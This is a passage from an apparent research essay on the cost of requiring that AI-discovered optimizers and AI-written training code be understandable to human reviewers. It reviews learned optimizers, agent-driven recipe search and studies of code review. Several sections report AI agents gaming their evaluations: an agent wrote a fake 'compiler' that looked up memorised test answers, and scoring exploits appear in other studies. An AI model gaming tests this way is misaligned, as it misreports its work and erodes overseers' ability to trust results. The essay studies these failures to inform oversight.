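Someone who knows optimizers can work out what each part of the formula does. The sum combines the 20 latest gradients using fixed coefficients $c_i$, much like *momentum*, a standard technique that keeps a weight moving in the direction it has been going. The function $\operatorname{erfc}(z) - 1$ falls from 1 to −1 as $z$ rises, so the weight moves against the gradient, and the factor in front limits how far it can move, however large the gradient is. Engineers call this limit *gradient clipping*. The factor is a step size that shrinks during training. If $t$ counts steps, the factor starts at 0.013 and falls to about 0.0011 after 10 steps and 0.00016 after 100. A reader can therefore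 predict that the rule would adapt slowly if the task changed late in a long run.

### What the formula lost

To measure how readability affects performance, Zheng and colleagues meta-trained several neural optimizers on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They compared the loss (lower is better) that each optimizer and the formula distilled from it reached on a slightly deeper network, with layers of 50, 20, 20 and 12 neurons, or roughly 41,000 weights.

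| Neural optimizer | Loss with the network | Loss with the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sees raw gradients, improved meta-training | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| Sees rescaled gradients | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| Sees rescaled gradients, improved meta-training | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Smaller network, rescaled gradients | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Smaller network, rescaled gradients and extra features | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

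Every formula did somewhat worse than its network, but every difference is smaller than the spread between results. For the best optimizer, the experiment can't distinguish the difference from zero. A difference too small to detect here could still matter a great deal in a large training run. Going from 0.08 to 0.09 is an increase of about 12%. If the reducible loss of a language model rose by that much, then at the scaling exponent of 0.074 it would take nearly five times as much computation to make up the difference. Nothing suggests, however, that this percentage would carry over from digit recognition to language.

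The formulas lost least when the network had received more informative inputs. The optimizer that distilled worst received only raw gradients. The one that distilled best also received gradients rescaled by running averages, as in the widely used optimizer Adam, and a few learned combinations of them. That optimizer also performed best, and the formula needed to match it was the simplest, with a complexity score of 67 compared with 221 for the one that distilled worst. The researchers conclude that a good rule is a simple combination of complex features. Rudin makes much the same argument about meaningful columns in tabular data.

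Requiring readability may reduce performance less than the large loss in the first row suggests, since a search can fail to find a readable rule that exists. The researchers also ran their formula search on Adam, which people wrote as a short formula. In one set of tests, the search's best formulas accounted for only 25% to 31% of the variation in Adam's output, though an earlier test with different settings reached 89%. Allowing longer formulas didn't reliably help. On a larger image classifier, formulas with complexity scores of 10 and 100 led to 93.5% and 95.4% accuracy, but one with a score of 200 led to 12%, barely better than guessing among ten categories.

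That larger classifier was ResNet-50, with 23.5 million weights. The neural optimizers needed too much memory to train it because they store extra information for every weight. The readable formula needed less memory, and after the researchers retuned its coefficients for the new task, it reached 95.40% accuracy. The best of 12 settings of stochastic gradient descent, a standard hand-designed method, reached 95.31%. Without a result from a neural optimizer, nobody can tell how much accuracy was lost by using the formula instead.

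### Studying the network instead of replacing it

A laboratory could also keep the neural optimizer and try to work out what it does. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) trained a neural optimizer for each of four tasks, the largest of which was an image classifier with 82,250 weights. All four beat Adam and two other standard optimizers, even though the researchers sampled 2,500 combinations of settings to tune each of the standard optimizers.

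They then froze an optimizer at one moment, fed it a range of gradients and plotted the change it would make to a weight. The slope of the curve is the step size, flattening at both ends indicates gradient clipping, and a shift up or down indicates momentum. They also looked for states where the optimizer's network settles when the gradient is zero. Near those states, simple linear equations describe the network well and give the strength of its momentum. For some of the optimizers, that strength exactly matched the best hand-tuned value. They also found step-size schedules and new ways of adapting the step size.

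Understanding an optimizer this way doesn't reduce its performance, because the optimizer runs unchanged. It does take researchers' time, which Leike calls a development tax. It also may not satisfy a strict rule, since finding momentum and clipping inside a network doesn't prove that the network does nothing else.

Later work has raised doubts about whether opaque optimizers are worth having. In 2022 Google researchers introduced VeLO, a learned optimizer that took about 4,000 months of chip time to meta-train. An outside evaluation the next year found that it still needed tuning and did not reliably beat ordinary optimizers. As long as that is true of large training runs, requiring optimizers to be readable would not make training worse, because the best ones available are already readable.

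### Lion and DiscoRL

Automated search has since produced both a very short training rule and a very opaque one. The short one is Lion, which Google researchers published in 2023. They started an evolutionary search from the code of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and let it mutate and test programs. The winning program contained redundant statements. After the researchers removed them, along with some that made no difference to quality, three lines remained:

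$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,$$
$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\operatorname{sign}(c_t) + \lambda x_{t-1}\big),$$
$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda x_{t-1}$ pulls weights gently towards zero. The unusual part is $\operatorname{sign}$, which discards the size of the averaged gradient and keeps only its direction, so every weight moves by the same amount apart from the pull towards zero. The team reported that Lion saved up to four-fifths of the computation for pre-training on one large image dataset and did about as well as Adam or somewhat better on language modelling. The result shows that a search can find a readable improvement and that people can simplify it afterwards. But Lion was compared with other short rules, so the result does not show what a neural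 optimizer might have achieved with the same search budget.

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The rule is a neural network that takes a learner's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets for the learner to move towards. It outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and also did well in environments that were not used to train the rule.

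DiscoRL's win over rules that were all written by people is the best sign so far that giving up readability can improve performance. But DiscoRL came from a large automated search, so some of its advantage may come from the search rather than from its opaque form. A formula distilled from the DiscoRL network would have helped separate the two effects, but the published comparison didn't include one.

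### How much do readable optimizers differ?

In the ResNet-50 test, the distilled formula beat the best of 12 settings of stochastic gradient descent by 0.09 points. Those settings ranged from 92.12% to 95.31%, a gap of over 3 points from tuning alone. A new optimizer can therefore easily look much better than the old ones if its inventors tune the old ones carelessly.

In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tried to compare optimizers for language models fairly by carefully tuning each of ten optimizers separately. Developers of new optimizers had often claimed that their methods trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. With fair tuning, the best were 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. Ferbach and colleagues report a larger saving, 40%, for their best optimizer, so the advantage may not shrink for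 every new method.

These comparisons suggest that a laboratory restricted to an old, well-understood optimizer would need perhaps 10% to 40% more computation than one that could use the best new optimizer. People can read all of these optimizers, so the range measures the extra computation needed when a laboratory keeps to older methods. That extra computation could become part of the legibility tax if reviewers understood only the older methods.

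### Improvements that arrive as code

Many AI-made improvements are now written as ordinary programs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version with an automatic evaluator, and builds on the most promising ones. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a rule the system found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind considers human-readable code an operational advantage because engineers can interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

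The rule is short enough to check by hand. If a job would use a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when $c$ and $m$ are equal and to more when they aren't. A machine where the job would take half of both resources scores −3, and one where it would take a quarter of the processors and half of the memory scores −3.25. The rule thus prefers balance, even at the price of a fuller machine, which avoids stranding memory on machines that have run out of processors.

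Google had also considered a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, but chose the rule because it performed better and was easier to interpret. The legibility tax was therefore negative in this case. But the company gave no figures for the rejected policy, and a job scheduler, unlike a training algorithm, doesn't determine what a model learns.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other results come closer to training code. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made one kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A company that rejected the change because nobody understood it would have missed that 1% reduction. AlphaEvolve also rewrote a small training procedure that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. The rewrite took 15 mutations and added about 150 lines. Some of the new lines randomly replace numbers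 during training, with a comment explaining that this encourages exploration, and others raise and lower a threshold in cycles of 2,000 steps. An engineer can follow each line, but the comments don't establish which additions help, or why.

By the next year, some of the results were harder to understand. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next AI chip. The same update reports that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Engineers can verify that a counterintuitive circuit computes the same function as the old one, but they can't test a counterintuitive change to a training recipe this way, because the change is meant to produce a different model.

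In *Glia*, Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI-made designs are understandable in the way that good human designs are. Their system designs software for running language models, such as routers that assign requests to graphics processors. Its agents form hypotheses and examine measurements, rather than mutating code and keeping whatever scores well. The agents found that processors were running out of memory and restarting 26% of requests, which wasted the work already done. So they kept some memory free and held back requests until there was room. Combined with a preference for short requests, this cut the average completion time from 40 seconds to under 23.

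With up to 100 simulations each, Glia's designs were on average 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast as those from three systems that evolve code. Hamadanian and colleagues also judged them easier to understand. One rival's program was full of adjustable constants, branches and unexplained thresholds. Both advantages probably came from finding the actual bottleneck. However, the researchers had no outside engineers try to explain or modify the code.

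### Agents that revise whole training recipes

Other agents now edit complete training scripts. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues gave teams of Claude agents three public recipes to improve. Each agent specialised in one area, such as data or model architecture. People did not intervene during the search.

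| Recipe | Trials | Changes that set a new best | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, with a 16 MB limit on code and model | 900 | 36 | 0.81% lower prediction error |
| NanoChat, a language model trained within a time limit | 200 | 5 | 38.7% higher benchmark score |
| Image classifier that must reach 96% accuracy | 97 | 4 | 4.59% less training time |

The percentages use different scales, so the middle row isn't necessarily the greatest achievement. Most of that row's gain came from an easily understood chain of edits. One agent found that some layers were using a slow routine for attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words. It changed the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use a fast routine, and later agents used the saved time to train on more text. For the image classifier, one improvement was skipping accuracy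 checks that were used only for logging.

Ning and colleagues report that the agents combined and adapted known techniques, and proposed nothing as novel as the original transformer. This makes the agents' changes easier to understand, because reviewers can look up known techniques. Only 45 of the 1,197 trials set a new best, so a reviewer of the final recipes could ignore the great majority of the edits.

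The agents also benefited from a legible record of their work. Every trial came with a one-sentence hypothesis, and later agents could read earlier hypotheses, code changes, scores and reasons for failure. In a 200-trial comparison on the first recipe, agents with this record found 16 improvements and agents without it found 3. The experiment removed the whole record at once, so it doesn't isolate the value of the written explanations, but the benefits of some documentation that reviewers need may offset the effort of writing it. The same recipe also created pressure against legibility, because code counted towards the size limit. One promising idea first failed because its submission was 2,056 bytes too large, and the software that packed each submission stripped out the comments to save space.

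In *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four Claude Opus 5.5 agents spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw language model with about 4 billion parameters. They raised its average score on six kinds of task from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions. On a separate set of tests that the agents didn't know about, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, compared with 47.9 for the developers' version. The post-training cost about $12,000.

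The agents applied four known methods in sequence: fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of several models, and further training on the model's own best answers. They also made small changes of their own. One agent noticed that its model repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next word, the method used for most of the test tasks. Training had rarely exposed the problem because words were sampled more randomly, so the agent switched a quarter of the training answers to the test's method. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the score rose from 49.7 to 57.3.

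A reviewer could understand that change fully. Another step is harder to justify. An agent took the difference between an averaged model and the original base model and multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.3. The code is a line of arithmetic. Measurements showed that this step improved the model's logic and somewhat weakened its knowledge, but not why. A reviewer reading the scripts would also miss a weakness in the data. The agents checked its format, length and difficulty, but rarely whether its answers were correct.

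Zhou and colleagues offer one of the few observations of how human control can hinder this kind of work. Earlier versions of Athanor required a set form for each recipe and approval for each experiment, and scheduled the work centrally. In the researchers' experience, these controls held stronger agents back more than they helped them. They give no measurement of the loss, and a form or an approval isn't the same as understanding. Still, the observation is plausible given the volume of work. The campaign ran 500 jobs, so half an hour of review for each would have taken 250 hours, more than twice the length of the campaign. Reviewing only the steps that led to the final model would take far less time but would leave the other experiments unreviewed.

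*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system one level further from the training run. It rewrites the code of a research agent, which in turn improves machine-learning programs and other software. Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, including a new way of choosing which solution to work on and new ways of managing the agent's memory. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that human engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. On a separate set of tasks, the share of cases in which the agent exploited flaws in its scoring fell from 55% to 32%. AIDE² accepted a rewrite only if it raised the grade, so an obscure improvement would have counted as much as a clear one. A rule requiring only that training pipelines be understood wouldn't cover such rewrites, even though they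 affect every pipeline the agent later writes.

### Why readable results may be misleading

All of these coding agents started from programs that people could already read. AlphaEvolve's users typically supply a naive, unoptimized solution as the first program, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with the system. Ning and colleagues began with public recipes, Zhou and colleagues provided starter code, and AIDE² began with a simplified version of an existing agent. The language models that wrote the edits had also learned programming largely from human code. A search like this tries variations on human methods first, so it will often return something that looks familiar, though not always, as the rival program that the Glia researchers criticised shows.

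When a search finds a program that reviewers understand, it shows that readable code can perform at least that well. The legibility tax also depends on how well the best program of any kind performs, which is unknown. Suppose a human recipe reaches a loss of 2.60 and an agent lowers it to 2.50 with edits that reviewers understand. If the best opaque recipe would reach 2.49, the tax is at most 0.01. If it would reach 2.30, the tax could be as high as 0.20.

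A direct measurement would give two searches the same starting point and the same amount of computation, and require only one of them to produce something that reviewers understand. None of the recipe-writing agents was tested this way. Ning and colleagues compared several ways of organising their agents, but every version was free to write obscure code. The agents still got their gains from techniques that people already knew, which is some evidence that a readability requirement would currently reduce performance only a little. If reviewers could understand all 45 of the winning edits, requiring them to be understandable would not have reduced those searches' performance. But nobody asked reviewers to try, and agents that search for longer, or know more than their reviewers, may depend less on familiar methods.

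## What does it take for people to understand AI-written code?

Nobody tested whether an engineer could explain the training recipes that those agents wrote. Testing that would take reviewers' time, which accuracy figures don't measure and which may be much of the burden of requiring people to understand the code.

Several recent experiments measured how quickly and how well programmers read code, much of it AI-written. They mostly used short Java and Python functions for jobs such as calculating an invoice, and none was designed to study machine-learning code, so applying the results to a training pipeline takes some guesswork.

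### Finding faults in unfamiliar code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and professional developers three small Java tasks. Each person wrote one solution alone, produced one with a chatbot's help, and only read the description of the third task. Nobody told them that their understanding would be tested. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece of code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked people to find them by reading. For the third task, people searched a prepared solution they had never seen.

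| Code | Planted faults found | Average time | Share of markings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the reader | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced by the reader with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The last row of the table applies to an outside reviewer of a training pipeline. Even so, reviewing small pieces of code takes less time than AI saves. People took 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce a solution with the chatbot and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. With a stranger's reading time added, the chatbot total is 18 minutes 39 seconds, still six minutes less than writing the code by hand. But the stranger misses a third of the faults.

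People had an advantage in reading their own code partly because they remembered it. They said they had remembered the original text for 59% of the faults they found in code they wrote alone, and 34% of those in code they produced with the chatbot. If AI agents write a whole pipeline, there may be no one who remembers it. People who relied most heavily on the chatbot understood the resulting code least. In the 33 interviews, ten people admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one of them described being done once the tests passed.

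### Judging a one-line check

Reviewers could save time by reading short statements of what the code should do instead of the code itself. One such statement is an *assertion*, a line that raises an error if a function's result lacks a required property. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge assertions that older GPT models had written for short functions. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, which is about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

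One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The incorrect assertion keeps repeats from the first list, so it compares this result with [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the incorrect assertion noticed the problem, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

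These rates would make review a weak filter. Suppose 10 of every 100 assertions are wrong. Reviewers would reject about five of the wrong ones and 23 of the 90 good ones. About 7% of the assertions they approved would still be wrong, compared with 10% before review.

Plain-English explanations, which an AI system could easily supply with its code, didn't improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than exact comments did. These incomplete comments also raised confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. This is a problem for any review process in which people mainly read the AI's account of its own work, because an incomplete account can make them feel that they have understood.

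Using more experienced reviewers may not solve the problem. In this study, neither programming experience nor Python expertise predicted accuracy, although in Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their programming skill higher found faults faster. More careful methods might help. When another ten programmers talked through their reasoning, most of those who judged an assertion incorrect had worked through a counterexample. Seven of the 12 judgments that drew on intuition were wrong.

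### What readability scores leave out

Automatic measures rate AI-written code more favourably. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human solutions with those of five AI models on 2,735 Python tasks, 1,000 from open-source projects and the rest from a programming-puzzle site. The AI version scored as more readable 57% of the time on the project tasks and 51% of the time on the puzzles, so AI and human code were about equally readable by these measures.

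In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with SonarQube, a tool that scans code for likely bugs and maintenance problems. It flagged fewer bugs in GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems than in human-written ones, though on the hardest problems GPT-4o's solutions sometimes had structural faults that the human-written ones lacked.

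Neither comparison tested whether people understood the code. Ye and colleagues calculated their scores from features such as naming, line length, blank lines and alignment. They had fitted the formula to 360 snippets that human experts had labelled readable or unreadable, and it agreed with those labels 74% to 78% of the time. Scores did not differ significantly between solutions that passed their tests and those that failed.

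When the AI version was less readable, the most common problem was needless complexity, followed by redundant comments. When the human version was less readable, it rarely had redundant comments, but it more often lacked necessary ones or had an inconsistent style. Asking the AI for a particular style raised the readability scores, so a laboratory could probably get tidier code with little effort.

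Tidy code can still contain a mistake that its reader doesn't understand well enough to notice. Suppose a program is meant to find a medical test result that predicts recovery:

`best = most_predictive(columns, outcomes)`

`train, test = split(patients)`

The program then uses the chosen column to fit a rule to the training patients, and measures the rule's accuracy on the test patients. The names are clear and each line does one thing. But suppose there are 100 patients, and coin tosses decide both who recovers and every entry in the 10,000 columns. The best column will match about 69 of the 100 outcomes by luck. Because the program chose that column using every patient, it will also match about 69% of outcomes among the test patients. The program will therefore report about 69% accuracy for a rule that will be right only half the time on new patients.

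The fix is to split the patients first, then choose the column using only the training group. A reader may understand what both lines do without knowing why their order matters. Testing the finished rule won't reveal the mistake either, because the test patients were already used to choose the column.

### Can a model stand in for the human reader?

If human readers are slow, a laboratory might ask a language model whether code is clear. Something like this worked for school maths, where OpenAI trained a model to write solutions for a small verifier and people also found them easier to check. *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models and people find the same code understandable.

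One study reused an earlier experiment in which 63 students and professional developers read Java snippets and answered questions about them. Participants said they understood the code in 69.5% of the readings, but they answered at least half of the questions correctly in only 50.2%. So asking human reviewers whether they understand code isn't a reliable test of whether they do.

Rong and colleagues asked nine language models the same questions. They also had each model summarise each snippet 50 times, on the theory that the summaries should agree if the model understands the code. Because a model can be consistently wrong, they had stronger models check the summaries.

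The models' agreement with people looks respectable until we compare it with a trivial strategy. The researchers' main measure was F1, which combines how many of the understandable snippets a model identifies with how often it is right when it calls a snippet understandable. The best scores were about 73%. But people had understood about 57% of the snippets, so calling every snippet understandable gives

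$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.57 \times 1}{0.57 + 1} \approx 0.726,$$

or 72.6%. Several models got exactly this score by doing exactly that. On AUROC, the measure from the heart-attack study on which guessing scores 0.5, most results were close to 0.5.

Agreement with professional developers was better, with F1 reaching 0.74 for one model at its most favourable cut-off. Rong and colleagues conclude that models understand code much as professionals do. Some of the improvement may be because professionals understood more of the snippets, which raises the F1 of any model that rates every snippet as understandable. Telling a model to answer as a bachelor's student or a senior engineer didn't reliably improve its agreement with that group.

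None of the models tested was more advanced than GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. A newer model would probably answer more of the questions correctly, but that might make it a worse stand-in for an engineer. If a model understands everything it reads, a laboratory can't use it to find the parts that will confuse a person. The verifiers in OpenAI's maths experiment were useful partly because they were weak, and nobody has established how weak a stand-in for an engineer should be.

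### How many hours would a review take?

If we assume that each piece of unseen Java code was 25 lines long, a time of 4 minutes 8 seconds per piece means a reviewer gets through roughly 360 lines an hour. Suppose also that the training run lasts 30 days, or 720 hours.

| | 500-line change | 20,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, at 25 lines per piece | 1.4 hours | 55 hours |
| The same, as a share of the run's 720 hours | 0.2% | 7.7% |
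| One reading, if the pieces had 10 lines | 3.4 hours | 138 hours |
| One reading, if the pieces had 40 lines | 0.9 hours | 34 hours |

The small change would hardly delay anything. The large one would take one person seven working days, or nine calendar days with a weekend, which is nearly a third of the length of the run. Several people could divide the work and finish sooner, but each would then have read only part of the code.

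One reading at this speed would also miss about a third of the faults. If three people each read all of the code and their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch $1 - 0.331^3$, or about 96%. The three readings would take 165 hours in total and, at the $10,000 a week assumed earlier for a reviewer, cost about $41,000, or 0.04% of the budget for a $100 million run. But when a fault is hard to see, readers' mistakes are related. If only one reader in ten notices it, as with the assertion about repeats, three readers have a 27% chance of catching it.

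The estimate also counts only the time to review each piece of a program separately, not the time to work out how the pieces affect each other. Divided into 25-line pieces, a 500-line change has 20 pieces and 190 pairs, while a 20,000-line change has 800 pieces and 319,600 pairs. If the pieces in one pair out of a hundred affect each other in a way that takes a minute to think through, that adds about two minutes to the small review and about 53 hours to the large one, almost doubling the time the large review takes.

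For a company with many agents, the number of changes may be a bigger problem than the length of each one. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, told an audience that he had been managing a few hundred agents that morning and that on some days he manages thousands or tens of thousands (Fortune, 2026). If 300 agents each produced one 500-line change a day, reading everything once would take 413 hours, or a full working day for 52 reviewers. Much of that code would have nothing to do with training, and a company could discard many changes before review.

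### Longer code hides more failures

Tests can take over some of this work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far a good test result can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 systems-programming tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads a common data format to about 110,000 for an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set used the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering one at a time, and a hidden test combines all three in one query.

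The measure was the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. The written specification already required the features to work together, so a program that met it would pass both sets and have a gap of zero.

Every agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. Letting agents keep revising their programs didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

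Length is only a rough guide, since it explained about a fifth of the variation between runs. Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, but some of the gap comes from parts that don't work together. There was also deliberate cheating, as when one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs and looked up the answers.

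Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the problem may shrink for tasks of a given size, but companies also give stronger models bigger tasks, which has the opposite effect. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed successful runs on tasks that would take a person over eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate.

SpecBench can support either side of the argument about understanding code. The visible tests made the programs look much better than they were, and a person who read the compiler would soon have found the lookup table. But the researchers measured the failures with better tests, without anyone reading thousands of lines of code.

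### Reading the code or testing the results

Cherny has described steps by which a team can hand more of its programming to AI, and the later steps don't depend on people reading the code. When something goes wrong, the team works out what information the model was missing and corrects the model's instructions so that the mistake doesn't recur. This requires giving Claude ways to check its own work from start to finish. Cherny relies on automated review at every step and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the harm code can do. He places Anthropic at the third step and himself at the fourth, and advises other teams to make sure they can trust their checks before moving on. InfoQ's *Inside the Development Workflow of Claude Code's Creator* (2026) also reports that he emphasizes rigorous verification of results.

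The experiments on human readers give this approach some support. People missed a third of the faults in code they had never seen and half of the incorrect assertions. A test that catches a fault once will usually catch it again, and running it another thousand times takes very little effort. A better specification also helps with every later program, while reading code carefully mostly helps with that code alone.

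The opposing argument, which some safety researchers make about research code in particular, is that specifications are incomplete. A research plan rarely specifies how to treat an unexpected imbalance in the data or how much rounding error is acceptable, and the right choice may become clear only as someone writes the code. Checking whether the program does what the researcher meant therefore takes judgment, unlike checking whether it sorts a list correctly. Repeated testing removes only the errors that the tests reveal, so the final program may still contain others.

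Researchers also tend to investigate disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones. Suppose scoring errors make ten methods look better than they are and ten look worse, and researchers investigate 80% of the disappointing results and 20% of the pleasing ones. If every investigation finds the error, two methods will still look worse than they are and eight will still look better. The medical program with 69% accuracy would probably be among the eight. In most fields, later work would expose the mistake, but in safety research a company might release a dangerous model because of a false result before anyone found the error.

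Proponents of this view concede that source code doesn't reveal how a trained model will behave, so experiments have to supply most of the evidence that it is safe. But they argue that experiments are themselves code, so someone who doesn't know what the code did can't be sure what the experiment tested.

This is a good reason not to rely on results alone, but it doesn't show that human readers would catch the errors that tests miss. The programmers Kaufman and colleagues tested judged one assertion at a time and still accepted half of the wrong ones. None of these studies compared how well people find the same faults by reading and by testing, and none used a training pipeline, where a test may take days of computation and a mistake may only make the model slightly worse. Engineers who review such pipelines could also run parts of the code.

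*I still care about the code*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests deciding how closely to read code based on how likely the AI is to go wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how likely someone is to notice it. Code still needs attention when a mistake would do great harm and be hard to detect.

By those criteria, engineers can rely mostly on tests for a GPU kernel that can be compared with a clearer version. The reward function, the data filter and the code that evaluates the finished model need much closer reading, because an error there can change what the model learns or hide the damage. If these parts made up 1,000 lines of a 20,000-line pipeline, three people could each read them once in a combined 8.3 hours, compared with 165 hours for the whole pipeline. Someone would also have to confirm that nothing in the other 19,000 lines changes the rewards, the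 data or the evaluation results.

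## How could the cost for a whole training pipeline be measured?

Researchers could measure how much the rule reduces performance by giving identical teams of AI agents the same training recipe to improve and the same amount of computation, and varying only what people have to understand. Reading only the riskiest parts of a pipeline would save reviewers' time, but it wouldn't show the size of that reduction.

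### Three conditions, four outcomes

Let each team have 200 training runs of equal size, starting from a recipe that already works. The conditions could be:

- *Free.* The agents may run any code, including neural networks that do part of the pipeline's work, and nobody reads it.
- *Reviewed.* Before each run, reviewers must show that they understand the change. If they can't, the agents have to explain it better, simplify it or drop it.
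- *Rewritten.* Another group of agents takes the recipe that a free team had reached after 180 runs and rewrites it until reviewers understand it. The last 20 runs go on checking that the new version still trains good models. Any part that nobody can explain has to go.

The reviewed condition applies the understanding requirement strictly. The rewritten condition applies a looser rule, which lets a laboratory search with code that nobody understands but not use it for the final, expensive run. This gives less protection during the search, but reviewers read one recipe instead of 200 changes. Because the rewriting starts from a free team's recipe, luck in the search affects the original and the rewritten version alike.

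Researchers should first record the quality of the final model at this fixed budget. They should retrain each final recipe several times and score it on hidden tests, because the score that led a team to choose a recipe is partly luck. When Zhou and colleagues' agents retested 23 of their best models, 19 had scored higher the first time than they did on average afterwards.

Researchers would need to measure the compute multiple separately for finding a recipe and for using it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) offers a method for measuring the search. Human experts and AI models each directed experiments that a fixed coding agent carried out, with up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip. If a model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert had needed all 40, the multiple was 2. Researchers could compare a reviewed team and a free team in the same way. To compare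 the finished recipes, they would have to train each one at several compute budgets because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, no stable law is known to link post-training compute to performance once the recipe changes.

The other two outcomes are elapsed time and reviewer hours, including hours spent on changes they reject. The numbers below are invented to show how the four outcomes can diverge.

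| Invented results | Free | Reviewed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model's score | 60.0 | 59.2 | 59.6 |
| Compute multiple of the finished recipe | 1 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Reviewer hours | 0 | 300 | 60 |
| Elapsed time | 5 days | 25 days | 10 days |

In this example, each of the 200 reviews takes an hour and a half, and two reviewers each read for six hours a day. The loss of 0.8 points looks minor, since 10% more computation would make up for it, adding three days to a 30-day training run on the same chips. The reviews add 20 days. When the free team finishes on day 5, the reviewed team has completed only 40 of its 200 runs, so the reviewed team would look much worse in a comparison at equal time than in one at equal compute.

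More reviewers would shorten the delay, but Ning and colleagues' ten agents completed about 18 trials an hour on one task. At half an hour per trial, reviewing them all would keep nine people reading around the clock.

### Testing understanding instead of asking for it

The reviewed condition means little if reviewers can pass a change by saying they understand it. Rong and colleagues found that people claim to understand code more often than they can answer questions about it. Research on program comprehension has better tests. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022) reviewed 95 experiments in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*. Participants answered questions about the code in 33 of them, worked out a program's output in 26 and looked for a bug in seven. Asking for opinions was also common, and seven experiments used no other measure.

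A reviewer who does well on one test may do badly on another. *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues, 2023) found seven studies that compared measures of comprehension, and five supported the view that the measures don't correlate. Using several tests would therefore be safer, and three seem well suited to training code.

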